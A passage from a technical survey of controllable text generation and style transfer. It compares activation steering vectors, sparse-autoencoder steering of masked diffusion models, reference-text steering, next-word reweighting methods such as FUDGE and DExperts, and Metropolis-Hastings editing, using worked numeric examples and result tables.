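Diallo and colleagues ran what they describe as the first human evaluation of steering vectors. They built vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them to every layer of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model responded to 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business, at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each of the 190 participants read the texts for one prompt and rated each text from 0 to 7 on every emotion and on how comprehensible it was.

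| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Five of the six vectors worked, but the one for surprise had no useful effect at any strength. With the joy vector, joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and fell at higher strengths.

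Texts stayed clear up to a strength of about 0.15. Beyond that, comprehensibility declined, most steeply for disgust and surprise, and word variety also fell. The researchers had already excluded strengths above 0.35 because the output was often incoherent. The useful range is therefore narrow and differs between emotions. It also depends on how many layers receive the vector, so a strength that suits one setup may not suit another.

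The abstract gives large effect sizes for disgust (0.616) and fear (0.540), but these measure how much the ratings depended on which emotion was the target. The effect sizes for steering strength were 0.291 and 0.113, compared with 0.488 for its effect on comprehensibility. This comparison somewhat understates steering's effect on emotion, because the emotion figures average over texts steered toward all six emotions, and only one of these should raise a given emotion's rating. It still confirms that the loss of clarity was large.

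The vectors were also not very selective. When Diallo and colleagues steered toward anger, participants saw more disgust and sadness as well. An automatic classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to over 0.5.

The study had no source texts, so it can't show whether a vector changes the tone of a message without changing its content.

### Steering a rewrite

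Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) tested this in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* They prompted a model to rewrite a text in a particular author's style and steered it during generation. The source text stays in the prompt, so the model can attend to the original words throughout, which OREO's masked model cannot do.

The A3S method splits style into aspects such as tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. For each aspect, the model paraphrases a sample of the author's writing four times with that aspect reversed, for example by making figurative language literal. Subtracting the paraphrases' average hidden state from the sample's gives one vector per aspect. A3S then merges the vectors, giving more weight to large components and to vectors that agree with the others.

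The aspects were hard to separate in the text. GPT-4.1 judged that vocabulary had changed most in 98.5% of the paraphrases meant to change it, but that structure had changed most in only 25.5% of those meant to change structure. The vectors shared a large common component. After Tran and colleagues removed it, 60% of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, so a plain average would cancel some of the information about style. A single vector may be enough for formality, but it seems to describe a particular person's writing poorly.

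Tran and colleagues measured preservation of the source in two ways. One was the similarity between learned sentence vectors, and the other used a classifier to test whether the source and the rewrite imply each other. These are the results for 3,600 pairs of Reddit texts and authors with Qwen3-4B, except that TinyStyler is a separate model trained for this task:

| System | Similarity to author's style | Similarity to source's meaning | Length relative to source |
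|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.737 | 0.607 | 14.3 |
| Prompt with analysis of the author's register | 0.533 | 0.796 | 25.6 |
| Style vectors | 0.512 | 0.729 | 2.2 |
| One contrastive vector | 0.655 | 0.770 | 1.6 |
| TinyStyler | 0.788 | 0.735 | 4.4 |
| A3S | 0.678 | 0.821 | 1.3 |

The simple prompt scored well on style mainly because the model copied phrases from the author's sample. Among the other systems, A3S preserved meaning best and came second on style to TinyStyler, whose training may give it an advantage on the style measure. In 210 human judgments on 70 short examples, annotators preferred A3S 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties.

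The result was much worse with another model, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters). When A3S steered it on tweets, the output's similarity to the source was only 0.551, compared with 0.704 for a single contrastive vector and 0.689 for the prompt with an analysis of register. A3S also scored lowest on the test of mutual implication, with 0.479, compared with 0.647 for the single vector and 0.706 for the prompt. Its tweets did sound more like the target author, but they kept less of the source's content.

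The steering strength controls this trade-off. On a separate set of Reddit texts, similarity to the author rose with the strength up to about 0.5, and beyond that similarity to the source fell sharply. A3S therefore searches for a suitable strength for each text. It rejects outputs that repeat themselves or never end, and it penalises predictions that differ greatly from the unsteered model's. The search doesn't compare the output with the source, so A3S, like OREO, doesn't directly check that the meaning is preserved.

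Tran and colleagues also tested changes in formality, using GYAFC sentences about entertainment and music. TinyStyler matched the target style best. A3S with Qwen kept the meaning best, and its similarity to the source was 0.775 in one direction and 0.732 in the other. GPT-4.1 preferred A3S in 50% of comparisons and TinyStyler in 45%. OREO was tested on a different part of the corpus with different measures, so we can't tell from these results whether a steered left-to-right model would beat it.

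### Steering compared with prompting

A modern left-to-right model will usually adopt a style if a user asks for it, so steering has to offer an advantage over prompting. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether it does. A model has to answer a request while expressing a concept, such as Shakespeare, and a judge scores the concept, the answer and the fluency from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 gets 1.

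*DIAL* gives these overall scores for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, taking the one for the difference between averages from earlier work:

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.322 |
| FLAS | 0.997 |
| Prompting | 1.049 |
| DIAL | 1.059 |
| Prompting and DIAL | 1.198 |

The classic steering vector does far worse than a prompt. The newer methods do about as well as a prompt, but each trains a network on thousands of concepts. DIAL's adapter has 20.6 million parameters and is trained to reproduce the model's own prompted behaviour at different intensities.

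DIAL's clearest advantage over a prompt is gradual control. As the steering strength rose from 0.5 to 2, the concept score rose steadily from 0.20 to 1.42. Asking for a given intensity in the prompt did not produce this gradual change. Prompts remain much better for exact requirements, such as a fixed format or a particular word. On 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, Gemma followed all the rules 72.8% of the time when the prompt stated them and at most 53.8% when DIAL supplied them through the hidden states. Using both raised Gemma's rate to 77.4%, but on Qwen2.5 the combination was slightly worse than the prompt alone.

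AxBench does check whether the answer fits the request, and a steered model can fail this check by drifting toward the concept. The check is less strict than what revision requires, since many different answers can fit the same request.

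## Steering masked diffusion language models

OREO fills one short gap in a finished text. A masked diffusion language model uses the same kind of prediction to write a whole text, starting from only masks. It computes new hidden states at every step, so it can be steered at dozens or hundreds of points. Nearly all research on this kind of steering has tested it on writing new text, and the one test on existing texts had poor results.

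### Writing a text from masks

Training resembles BERT's, except that the share of masked tokens varies from text to text and can reach 100%. Each text gets a random masking rate t between 0 and 1, and each of its tokens is masked with probability t. The model learns to predict the masked tokens, and dividing the loss by t keeps heavily masked texts from dominating.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe the usual way of writing:

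1. Start with a fixed number of masks, after a prompt if there is one.
2. Predict a word for every masked position, using the text on both sides.
3. Pick some of these positions, usually the ones where the model is most confident, and write the predicted words there.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no masks remain.

The model normally keeps a word once it has written it, so the order in which it fills positions matters. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, on school maths problems. Dream solved 8% of them when it filled the positions in random order and 59% when it filled the least uncertain ones first.

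OREO fills its few masks from left to right and stops after at most four rounds, whereas the diffusion models in the steering experiments took between 30 and 1,024 steps. OREO can also replace the same word in more than one round.

OREO shifts the surrounding hidden states once and holds them fixed while it fills the gap, but a diffusion model recomputes its hidden states at every step. An earlier shift affects later steps only through the words it helped to choose, so a steering method has to apply the shift again at each one.

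### Features from sparse autoencoders

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, steered the models MDLM and SEDD (124 million parameters each), Dream, and LLaDA (8 billion parameters). They used sparse autoencoders to choose the steering directions.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's hidden states. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers h, called features, and its decoder rebuilds the state from them:

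h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_D gives one feature's direction in the space of hidden states. The rebuilt state x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most features at zero. The autoencoders of Zhou and colleagues have 12,000 to 16,000 features, of which only 32 can be nonzero for any one state. This limit encourages features that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic.

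Not every feature has a clear meaning. Wang and colleagues had a language model describe features, then checked whether each description predicted where the feature was active. The description of one feature as "Internet of Things" was 93% accurate, while the description of another as the letter "e" was only 29% accurate.

To find features for an attribute, Zhou and colleagues compared sports news with business news, positive film reviews with negative ones, and formal text with informal text. They ranked each feature by its effect size:

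d = (average for target texts − average for contrasting texts) / √(mean of the two variances)

If a feature averages 0.9 on positive reviews and 0.3 on negative ones, with a variance of 0.09 in both groups, then d = 0.6/0.3 = 2. Steering used the top 20 features per layer. Lower-ranked features were more likely to change another attribute as well. For example, some sentiment features also affected formality.

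### When an attribute takes shape

Zhou and colleagues then recorded these features while the models generated text. They kept the texts that a classifier confidently labeled as having the attribute, and measured how much of the features' growth occurred in each part of the generation process.

In MDLM's deepest tested layer, topic reached half of its total growth at step 22 of 1,024 (2% of the way through), while sentiment took until step 232 (23%). Topic also grew early in SEDD, with 75% of its growth in the first eighth of the steps.

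The larger models followed other patterns. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth for sentiment came in the first eighth, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all three attributes formed in the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues think this is because Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model. Topic therefore does not always form first, and a schedule that suits one model could steer another at the wrong time.

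These measurements show when an attribute becomes readable in the hidden states. The best time to steer could be different, because the probe experiments showed that a readable property doesn't always influence the predicted words.

### Steering while the attribute forms

The method of Zhou and colleagues changes each selected feature j at step t:

h̃_j = h_j + α · r · w(t) · δ_j

Here δ_j is the feature's average for target texts minus its average for contrasting texts, α is the overall strength, and w(t) is a schedule between 0 and 1. The factor r balances the attributes when the user steers several at once. Topic features separate their two classes two to three times as strongly as sentiment features do, so without r the same α would steer topic too strongly.

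The decoder turns the changed features into a state x̃. Since the autoencoder never rebuilds a state perfectly, the method adds back the part that it missed:

x′ = x − x̂ + x̃ = x + α · r · w(t) · Σ δ_j u_j

where u_j is the direction of feature j. The second form holds as long as no feature would become negative. It shows that the method adds one fixed vector, with a strength that varies over time. In other words, it is a steering vector built from 20 selected features.

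To set w(t), Zhou and colleagues divide the steps into blocks and measure each block's share of the features' growth. They then divide every share by the largest one. With invented shares for four blocks:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of growth | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| w(t) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |

Uniform steering would use a weight of 1 throughout, even in the fourth block, where the attribute has already formed and more steering can do mostly harm.

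### The efficiency theorem

Zhou and colleagues support this schedule with a theorem about how to spend a limited budget. Let α_t be the strength at step t, s_t the gain in the attribute per unit of strength, and c_t a number that sets the cost. The cost is the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions. This is lowest without steering, so for small shifts it grows with the square of the strength. Over all steps,

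shift in the attribute: E = Σ α_t s_t

cost: B = ½ Σ c_t α_t²

For a fixed cost, the shift is largest when α_t is proportional to s_t/c_t. Compared with a uniform schedule of the same cost, the best schedule achieves

E_best / E_uniform = √((Σ s_t²/c_t)(Σ c_t)) / Σ s_t

Take two steps with gains of 3 and 1, and let both c_t be 1:

| Schedule | Strengths | Cost | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
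| Best | 1.34 and 0.45 | 1 | 4.02 + 0.45 ≈ 4.47 |

The best schedule shifts the attribute about 12% further than the uniform schedule at the same cost, which matches the formula's ratio of √(10 × 2)/4 ≈ 1.118. It could also reach the uniform schedule's shift of 4 at 80% of the cost.

The reason is the same as for OREO's gradient step. With equal costs, the budget fixes the length of the vector of strengths, and the shift is the dot product of this vector with the gains. If the two gains were equal, uniform steering would be best. If only one of eight equally costly blocks had any gain, the best schedule would produce √8 (about 2.8) times the shift of uniform steering.

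In a real model, s_t and c_t are unknown, so Zhou and colleagues use the growth of the features in place of the gain and assume that the cost changes little between steps. If both assumptions held exactly, their measured schedules would shift the attribute 1.2 to 2.2 times as far as uniform steering. The theorem also covers only small shifts, but their experiments often raised an attribute's score from about a third to 90% or more.

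They tested a weaker prediction, that attributes which form more abruptly should benefit more from the schedule. In MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, the three attributes ranked as predicted. One model's ranking would match by chance one time in six, so all three would match about once in 216. In Dream, where the attributes form at almost the same time, the ranking was only partly right.

### Control and quality

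For each method, Zhou and colleagues generated 200 texts at each of 20 strengths. They picked the strength with the highest attribute score among those that met limits on perplexity and fluency. The numbers in each cell are averages over sentiment, topic and style, steered one at a time. The first is a classifier's average confidence in the target attribute, in per cent, and the second is a language model's rating of fluency from 1 to 5.

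| Model | No steering | Uniform | Adaptive schedule | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2 / 2.32 | 89.5 / 2.06 | 89.1 / 2.15 | 69.9 / 1.34 |
| SEDD | 33.4 / 2.23 | 97.7 / 2.00 | 89.1 / 2.17 | 97.1 / 2.12 |
| LLaDA | 35.1 / 3.56 | 95.0 / 2.56 | 84.8 / 2.97 | 52.8 / 3.41 |
| Dream | 30.8 / 3.75 | 99.5 / 2.05 | 98.8 / 2.21 | 95.5 / 2.96 |

The schedule's advantage is clearest on MDLM, where it gave almost the same control as uniform steering with a perplexity of 59.7 instead of 86.3. Unsteered text had a perplexity of 46.0. On SEDD and LLaDA, the schedule also kept the text more fluent, but its control was 9 to 10 points lower, so the table doesn't show which method is better on those two models.

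Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the two at equal control, and the schedule gave better quality in 82% of cases. At equal quality, it gave more control in only 47%. A schedule with a better trade-off should do better in both comparisons, unless many cases are ties. So the evidence that it does less damage is stronger than the evidence that it allows more control. They also report that, at the same α, the schedule gave at least equal quality in 97.5% of comparisons, but this is unsurprising because its weights never exceed 1, so it steers less in total.

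An ordinary steering vector looks like the better choice for Dream. It gave 3 points less control than the adaptive schedule but produced much more fluent text. When the researchers steered Dream toward several attributes at once, the schedule's average fluency fell to 1.34, below the 1.69 of uniform steering. Both are less than half the unsteered 3.75, which was supposed to be the lower limit.

The schedule also affected other attributes less. On MDLM, it moved their scores by up to 33 percentage points, compared with up to 57 for uniform steering. A shift of 33 points is still a large side effect for anyone who wants to change only the tone of a text.

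The schedule needs less tuning than uniform steering. With a single strength for all seven combinations of attributes, the schedule lost 0.2 to 1.2 points of control on average compared with the best strength for each combination, while uniform steering lost 1.4 to 9.2 points.

### Which positions to steer

At any step, some positions already have words and the others are still masked. Wang and colleagues describe shifting the states either at all positions or only at the masked ones. A shift at a masked position acts directly on the word the model is about to predict. A shift at a finished word can't change that word, but it can affect predictions at the remaining masks through attention, and OREO relies entirely on this indirect effect.

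Wang and colleagues steered all positions in Dream and only the masked ones in LLaDA. They did not run both options on the same model, so their results don't show which is better. They also give examples from Dream in which they steered only a few positions per step. With a feature for audio equipment and the opening "Once upon a time", steering five positions produced a sentence about adjusting the volume before a story continued. Steering fifteen made the topic stronger, but the story disappeared and the sentence described a test of surround sound.

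They also compared Dream with Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model of about the same size, steering both with sparse autoencoder features. Their score adds the gain in the target concept to 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream scored up to 0.38 and Qwen2.5 scored −0.02. In a middle layer, Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher than Dream, 0.14 to 0.11.

A shift also has to keep working as the masks disappear, and Park and Jo found that it can stop working. With every token of the answer masked, they optimised a vector to make LLaDA give a new answer, such as "Inter Miami" for the team Lionel Messi plays for, and used the vector to edit the model's weights. They then took the cases where the edited model predicted the whole answer correctly from masks, and revealed the first token. The model got at least one remaining token wrong in 33% of these cases with two-token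 answers and 53% with four-token answers. Including partly revealed answers in the optimisation raised success on four-token answers from 27% to 73%.

Their study is about facts, but an attribute vector computed at a single masking rate could have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting hidden states at many masking rates. OREO also faces this risk because it computes its shift before masking the span. The shift helps on average, but Li and colleagues did not test whether its effect fades toward the end of a longer masked span.

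### Steering with a reference text

A steering vector summarises many examples, but a single text can also serve as the guide. Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, run the model on a reference text at the same time as on the text it is writing. At each step they mask the reference to the same degree as the new text, so that the hidden states are comparable. They then update the states at selected layers:

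h ← h + α (A(h_ref) − A(h))

The operator A replaces each state with the average over a window of neighbouring positions. With α = 1, the update replaces the new text's local average with the reference's, while each position keeps its deviation from the average. For example, if one number in a state is 2.5, its local average is 2, and the reference's local average is 5, the result is 5.5. Averaging should keep properties that neighbouring words share, such as sentiment, and blur the individual words.

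A classifier labeled 97.7% to 100% of LLaDA's steered 50-token continuations as positive, depending on the steering strength. The best competing method, which selects among several candidates during generation, reached 69.4%. On MDLM, steering reached 43.4% to 65.2%, compared with 37.4% for the best competing method. Avrahami and Nachmani also steered texts toward space, religion and science, using only five references per topic. A language model rated 84% to 98% of these texts as clearly on topic.

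Steering worked better in the early steps than in the late ones, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that sentiment grows early in LLaDA. Shuffling the reference in chunks of ten words hardly reduced accuracy (from 97.3% to 96.0%), but shuffling every word reduced it to 61.3%. Accuracy was 46.7% with a reference that changed sentiment halfway through.

ILRR is poorly suited to preserving a text's content while another method changes its tone. If the text serves as its own reference, ILRR transfers its sentiment, which the user wants to change, and loses most of its wording. Even at the highest strength, few four-word sequences from the reference appeared in the output. A smaller averaging window copied more of them but raised perplexity. Avrahami and Nachmani wanted low overlap because they were generating new texts, and they did not measure whether the reference's facts were preserved.

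### Editing an existing text

Most researchers who use diffusion models to rewrite texts train the weights for the task. In *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling*, Padole, Awate and Bhattacharyya (2025) fine-tuned a model on pairs of complex and simple sentences. The model takes the source sentence as input and generates the new version from masks, and at each step a separate model picks the candidate closest in meaning to the source. *Diff4TST* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fine-tuned diffusion model, and treats style transfer as copying some words and editing others.

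Diandaru, Elshabrawy and colleagues (2026), in *TimpaTeks*, edit existing texts without any training and measure how well the content survives. They tested two methods with LLaDA, and one of them, TimpaSteer, works on hidden states. It is the closest relative of OREO among diffusion methods:

1. Compute a steering vector for each layer from the average states of target and source texts.
2. Compare the hidden state of every word with this vector. Words that point away from the target are likely to be masked.
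3. Refill the masks over several steps, adding the steering vector each time. All other words stay as they are.

The other method, TimpaTeks, uses probabilities in both places. A left-to-right model scores each word under two prompts, and Δ is the change in the word's log-probability. In "Amazing movie! Possibly the best movie I've ever watched", the words "amazing" and "best" become less likely when the prompt describes a mean critic instead of a generous one. The method masks a word with probability

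p = tanh(max(0, −Δ − 0.1) / 0.5)

so a word with Δ = −0.6 has a 76% chance. LLaDA then fills the gaps with a prompt that asks for the target attribute.

In the hardest test, each method rewrote 100 short explanations of school subjects for a five-year-old, a high-school student and an expert. A language model that was not told the intended audiences then ranked the three versions from simplest to most advanced. The error is the average difference between the assigned rank and the intended one.

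| Method | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| LLaDA rewrites the whole text | 0.084 |
| TimpaTeks, masking every word past the threshold | 0.282 |
| TimpaTeks, masking random words | 0.664 |
| TimpaSteer, masking every word past the threshold | 0.924 |

Ranking the versions at random would give an average error of 0.89, so this variant of TimpaSteer did not adapt the texts to their readers at all. It still had the highest average quality rating (covering facts, meaning and structure), because 43% of its outputs were exact copies of the source.

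The tuning may have encouraged this copying. Diandaru and colleagues chose TimpaSteer's settings using a score that gave half its weight to factual accuracy and preservation of the source, and a copy does well on both. They also suggest that the audience's level may not correspond to a single direction in the hidden states. TimpaSteer's edits were not reliably faithful either. In a separate check of 100 of its explanations, 74 had changed facts or lost part of the meaning.

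TimpaTeks made different mistakes. Among 100 failed edits of film reviews and sentences about pets, only 8 drifted from the source's meaning. In 50 cases the method had masked too little, and in 42 it had changed the main word but not its surroundings. For example, it might replace "dog" with "cat" in a sentence about guiding a blind owner. OREO could catch some of these errors because it scores the new text and can edit another span, whereas TimpaTeks makes a single pass.

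The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because TimpaSteer differs from TimpaTeks both in how it selects words and in how it refills them. A language model gave all the content ratings, and no human checked them. Both methods refill exactly the positions they masked, so unlike OREO they can't make a text longer or shorter.

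## Control through output probabilities, sampling and prompts

A user who can't change a model's hidden states can still control what it writes. They can adjust the probabilities of the next word, propose changes to a whole sentence and keep those that score well, or, most simply, ask a large model for a rewrite. These methods are alternatives to OREO, and most need less access to the model.

### Reweighting the next word

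Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from Bayes' rule. Suppose a left-to-right model has written the words x_1 to x_{i−1}, and the finished text should have the attribute a. The probability of the next word is then

P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, a) ∝ P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) · P(a | x_1, …, x_i)

where ∝ means that the products still have to be divided by their sum. The language model supplies the first factor and a small classifier supplies the second. Because the classifier has to judge unfinished texts, Yang and Klein train it on every opening stretch of each labelled sentence, using the label of the complete sentence. It learns to predict whether the text will turn out formal, so a word can gain probability because formal wording tends to follow it. To save time, FUDGE considers only the 200 most probable next words.

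Suppose the text so far is "Her talk was" and there are three candidates (with invented numbers):

| Next word | Language model | Classifier, P(formal) | Product | FUDGE | With the classifier's probability squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dope | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| great | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| excellent | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

FUDGE makes "dope" unlikely but ranks "great" above the more formal "excellent", because the language model assigns "great" four times the probability of "excellent". Squaring the classifier's probability strengthens the control enough to put "excellent" first. Yang and Klein don't use such an exponent because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

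*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) replaces the classifier with a small language model trained to write in either of two styles, depending on a code at the start of the text. If a word is more probable under the "formal" code than under the "informal" one, it is evidence of formality, and Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into a classification. Two runs of the small model score the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier needs a separate run for every candidate word. Comparing the two probabilities also cancels whatever the styles share. For example, a model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so the comparison doesn't push other texts toward the subject of films.

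Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models, an expert trained on text with the attribute and an anti-expert trained on text without it:

P̃(x) ∝ P(x) · (P⁺(x) / P⁻(x))^α

In DExperts, if the expert gives "excellent" a probability of 0.3, the anti-expert gives it 0.1 and α is 2, the word's probability is multiplied by 9 before normalisation. The researchers steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text on 10,000 harmless openings. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 52% to 13% with DExperts and to 22% with GeDi. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32 with DExperts and to 60 with GeDi. Training on about 650 toxic comments was enough for DExperts to match GeDi's control.

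All three methods add something to each word's score before the softmax. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a paper on hidden influence in commercial chatbots, writes this as

z′(x) = z(x) + λ s(x)

where z is the model's score and s is any outside scoring function. To reach a desired distribution Q, it is enough to set s(x) = log(Q(x)/P(x))/λ, as long as Q uses only words that the model considers possible. Shifting the last hidden state is a restricted version of the same operation. Since the LM head is linear, adding a vector v to that state adds w_x·v to the score of word x, where w_x is the word's weight vector. In a base-size model, v has 768 numbers and the vocabulary about 50,000 tokens, so most combinations of score changes are out of reach. The greater freedom of reweighting is useful only if s is a good guide to the attribute.

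### What reweighting does to meaning

Reweighting the next word's probabilities preserves a source text only if the underlying model takes that text as input. Yang and Klein tested such a case by translating informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. They compared FUDGE with the translation model alone and with a second model that rewrote the finished translation. BLEU here measures overlap with fluent human translations, and formality is the average probability of "formal" given by a separate classifier.

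| System | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Translation alone | 17.0 | 0.45 |
| Translation with FUDGE | 18.0 | 0.51 |
| Translation, then rewriting | 7.9 | 0.96 |

The rewriting model, which Yang and Klein fine-tuned on GYAFC, made nearly everything formal but lost more than half the overlap. FUDGE kept the overlap but changed the formality only slightly, often by correcting punctuation or capital letters.

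Liu and colleagues tried DExperts on rewriting by replacing GPT-2 with BART, a model trained to reconstruct its input. They present only a few examples and call the work preliminary. "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" became "A very nice restaurant", which is positive and fluent but drops most of the content. BART receives the source text, but the expert and anti-expert receive only the words generated so far, so they can't detect when a positive word contradicts the source.

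*Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) adapts PPLM to edit a given text, steering BART with about 100 gradient steps. A KL penalty keeps the word probabilities close to those of unsteered BART, which would reproduce the source. When the method steered a sentence about friends who rent bad films toward mentioning a place, the output began "Me have a group of lads in Brisbane and rent horrible videos". This adds a place and keeps the topic, but the grammar is worse than in the source.

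Reweighting is much faster than PPLM's gradient steps. On the same graphics card, a continuation of up to 20 tokens took 0.09 seconds with plain GPT-2, 0.28 with GeDi, 0.33 with the largest version of DExperts and 25.4 with PPLM. But all these methods write from left to right and can't revise an earlier word when a later one makes it unsuitable.

### Proposing and rejecting edits

Metropolis-Hastings sampling can revise any word in a sentence. It proposes a small random change, scores the whole sentence before and after, and keeps the change with a probability that depends on the two scores. *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to sentence editing. At each step, it picks a random word and proposes replacing it, deleting it or inserting a new one, each with a probability of one third. The new words come from a left-to-right and a right-to-left model used together.

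A masked model reads the text on both sides of a gap, so it seems well suited to suggesting new words. The simplest approach is to mask a word, draw a new one from the model's predictions and repeat. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, show that this is flawed because training a masked model doesn't ensure that its predictions for different gaps agree. For example, suppose a text consists of two letters, each either a or b. Given the second letter, the model predicts that the first is the same with a probability of 0.99. Given the first letter, it assigns a and b equal probability in second place. The first prediction implies that the letters are closely linked and the second that they are independent, so no single distribution over two-letter texts fits both. Repeated resampling may settle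 into some distribution, but it need not be the one the user wants.

Goyal and colleagues therefore use the masked model only to generate suggestions and define the target distribution separately. They give each sentence X an energy E(X), which is low for good sentences, and make its target probability proportional to e^(−E(X)).

Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, build an energy for revising a source text X₀:

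E(X) = E_fluency(X) + α E_attribute(X) + β E_changed(X, X₀) + γ E_meaning(X, X₀)

The fluency term is the negative sum of BERT's scores for the actual tokens, each masked in turn. The attribute term is −log P(a | X), from a classifier. The third term counts the positions where the token differs from the source, and the fourth measures the loss of BERTScore similarity to the source. Unlike OREO, this method therefore compares every version with the source. It also needs no gradients, so it can use any classifier whose scores are available.

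The chain starts from the source. At each step it masks one position and draws a new word from BERT's predictions. The probability of accepting the new sentence X′ is

A = min(1, e^(E(X) − E(X′)) · q(old) / q(new))

where q(old) and q(new) are the probabilities BERT gives to the old and the new word at the mask.

### One acceptance, computed

Suppose BERT proposes to replace "dope" with "excellent" in "her dope talk changed my mind". With α = 1, β = 3, γ = 0 and invented scores, the energy changes as follows:

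| Term | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 20.0 | 19.0 | −1.00 |
| Attribute, with P(formal) rising from 0.04 to 0.60 | 3.22 | 0.51 | −2.71 |
| Changed words | 0 | 3 | +3.00 |
| Total | 23.22 | 22.51 | −0.71 |

The lower energy makes the new sentence e^0.71 ≈ 2.03 times as probable under the target. If BERT gives "excellent" a probability of 0.10 and "dope" 0.02, then

A = 2.03 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.41

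so the chain accepts the edit 41% of the time. If β were 1.5, the ratio would be 1.82 and the chain would always accept.

The factor q(old)/q(new) corrects for BERT proposing "excellent" five times as often as "dope". In one attempt at this position, the chance of moving from "dope" to "excellent" is 0.10 × 0.41 = 0.041. The chance of moving back is 0.02, the probability that BERT proposes "dope", because the chain always accepts that step. If the chain is at the "excellent" version 2.03 times as often as at the "dope" version, moves in the two directions are equally common (2.03 × 0.02 = 0.041). The acceptance rule creates this balance for every pair of sentences, so once the chain reaches the target distribution, it stays there.

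### What convergence promises

As the number of steps grows, the share of time the chain spends on each sentence approaches that sentence's target probability, whichever sentence the chain starts from. This requires that the chain can reach every sentence from every other and doesn't get caught in a fixed cycle.

The chain never settles on a best sentence, and a single draw from it can still be poor. The target distribution also reflects any classifier errors, so the chain will visit a faulty sentence more often if the classifier scores it as formal.

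A short run doesn't achieve even this. Suppose the chain must change "ice cream" to "fried chips" one word at a time, and that "fried cream" and "ice chips" both have an energy 7 higher than "ice cream". The chance of proposing and accepting either intermediate phrase in one attempt is min(q(new), e^(−7) q(old)), which is at most e^(−7), or about 1 in 1,100. Mix and Match visits each position only 8 to 15 times. Goyal and colleagues reduce this problem by masking several words at once, which lets the chain skip a bad intermediate sentence.

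In paraphrasing experiments, Miao and colleagues replaced every word of the starting sentence with a random one. The results were still unsatisfactory after 100 rounds, although in theory the start makes no difference. They therefore started from the source sentence and took the first version whose BLEU with the source fell below 55. This keeps many of the original words, partly because the run is short, but it can still lose meaning, as when "how should i control my emotion" became "how do i control my anger". The sampler accepted all replacements but only 8% to 11% of insertions and 3% to 5% of deletions, so sentence length changed slowly.

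Stopping early is less of a problem when the requirement is a strict rule, such as a grammar, than when it is an attribute like formality, which no such rule defines. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a chain over a language model's outputs. The chain starts from a text that already obeys a given grammar and runs for a fixed number of steps. It never accepts a text that breaks the grammar, because such texts have a target probability of zero, so stopping at any point gives a valid text.

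### How well Mix and Match edits

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested changes of formality in both directions on 1,051 GYAFC sentences about entertainment and music. With more weight on the attribute, the classifier in the energy gave 91% of the outputs the target label. An independent classifier labelled as formal only 23% of the outputs meant to be formal, but also only 9% of the human formal rewrites, so its results are hard to use. With more weight on meaning, BLEU rose from 17.8 to 27.7, and the average number of changed tokens fell from 5.2 to 2.5. The two older systems had a BLEU of 14 to 16.

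The outputs were less fluent than those of the older systems, with a perplexity of about 200 compared with 123 and 144. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this to the method's small edits, which often leave emoticons and asterisks in place. The method also can't delete a token, because it keeps the length of the source.

Its edits work better for sentiment, where changing a few words is often enough. For example, it changed "among the worst i have encountered" to "among the finest i have encountered". In another task, making the characters in short stories more active, it changed "mary needed new shoes" to "mary got new shoes". The penalty for changed words is small because only one word differs, but the new sentence describes a different event.

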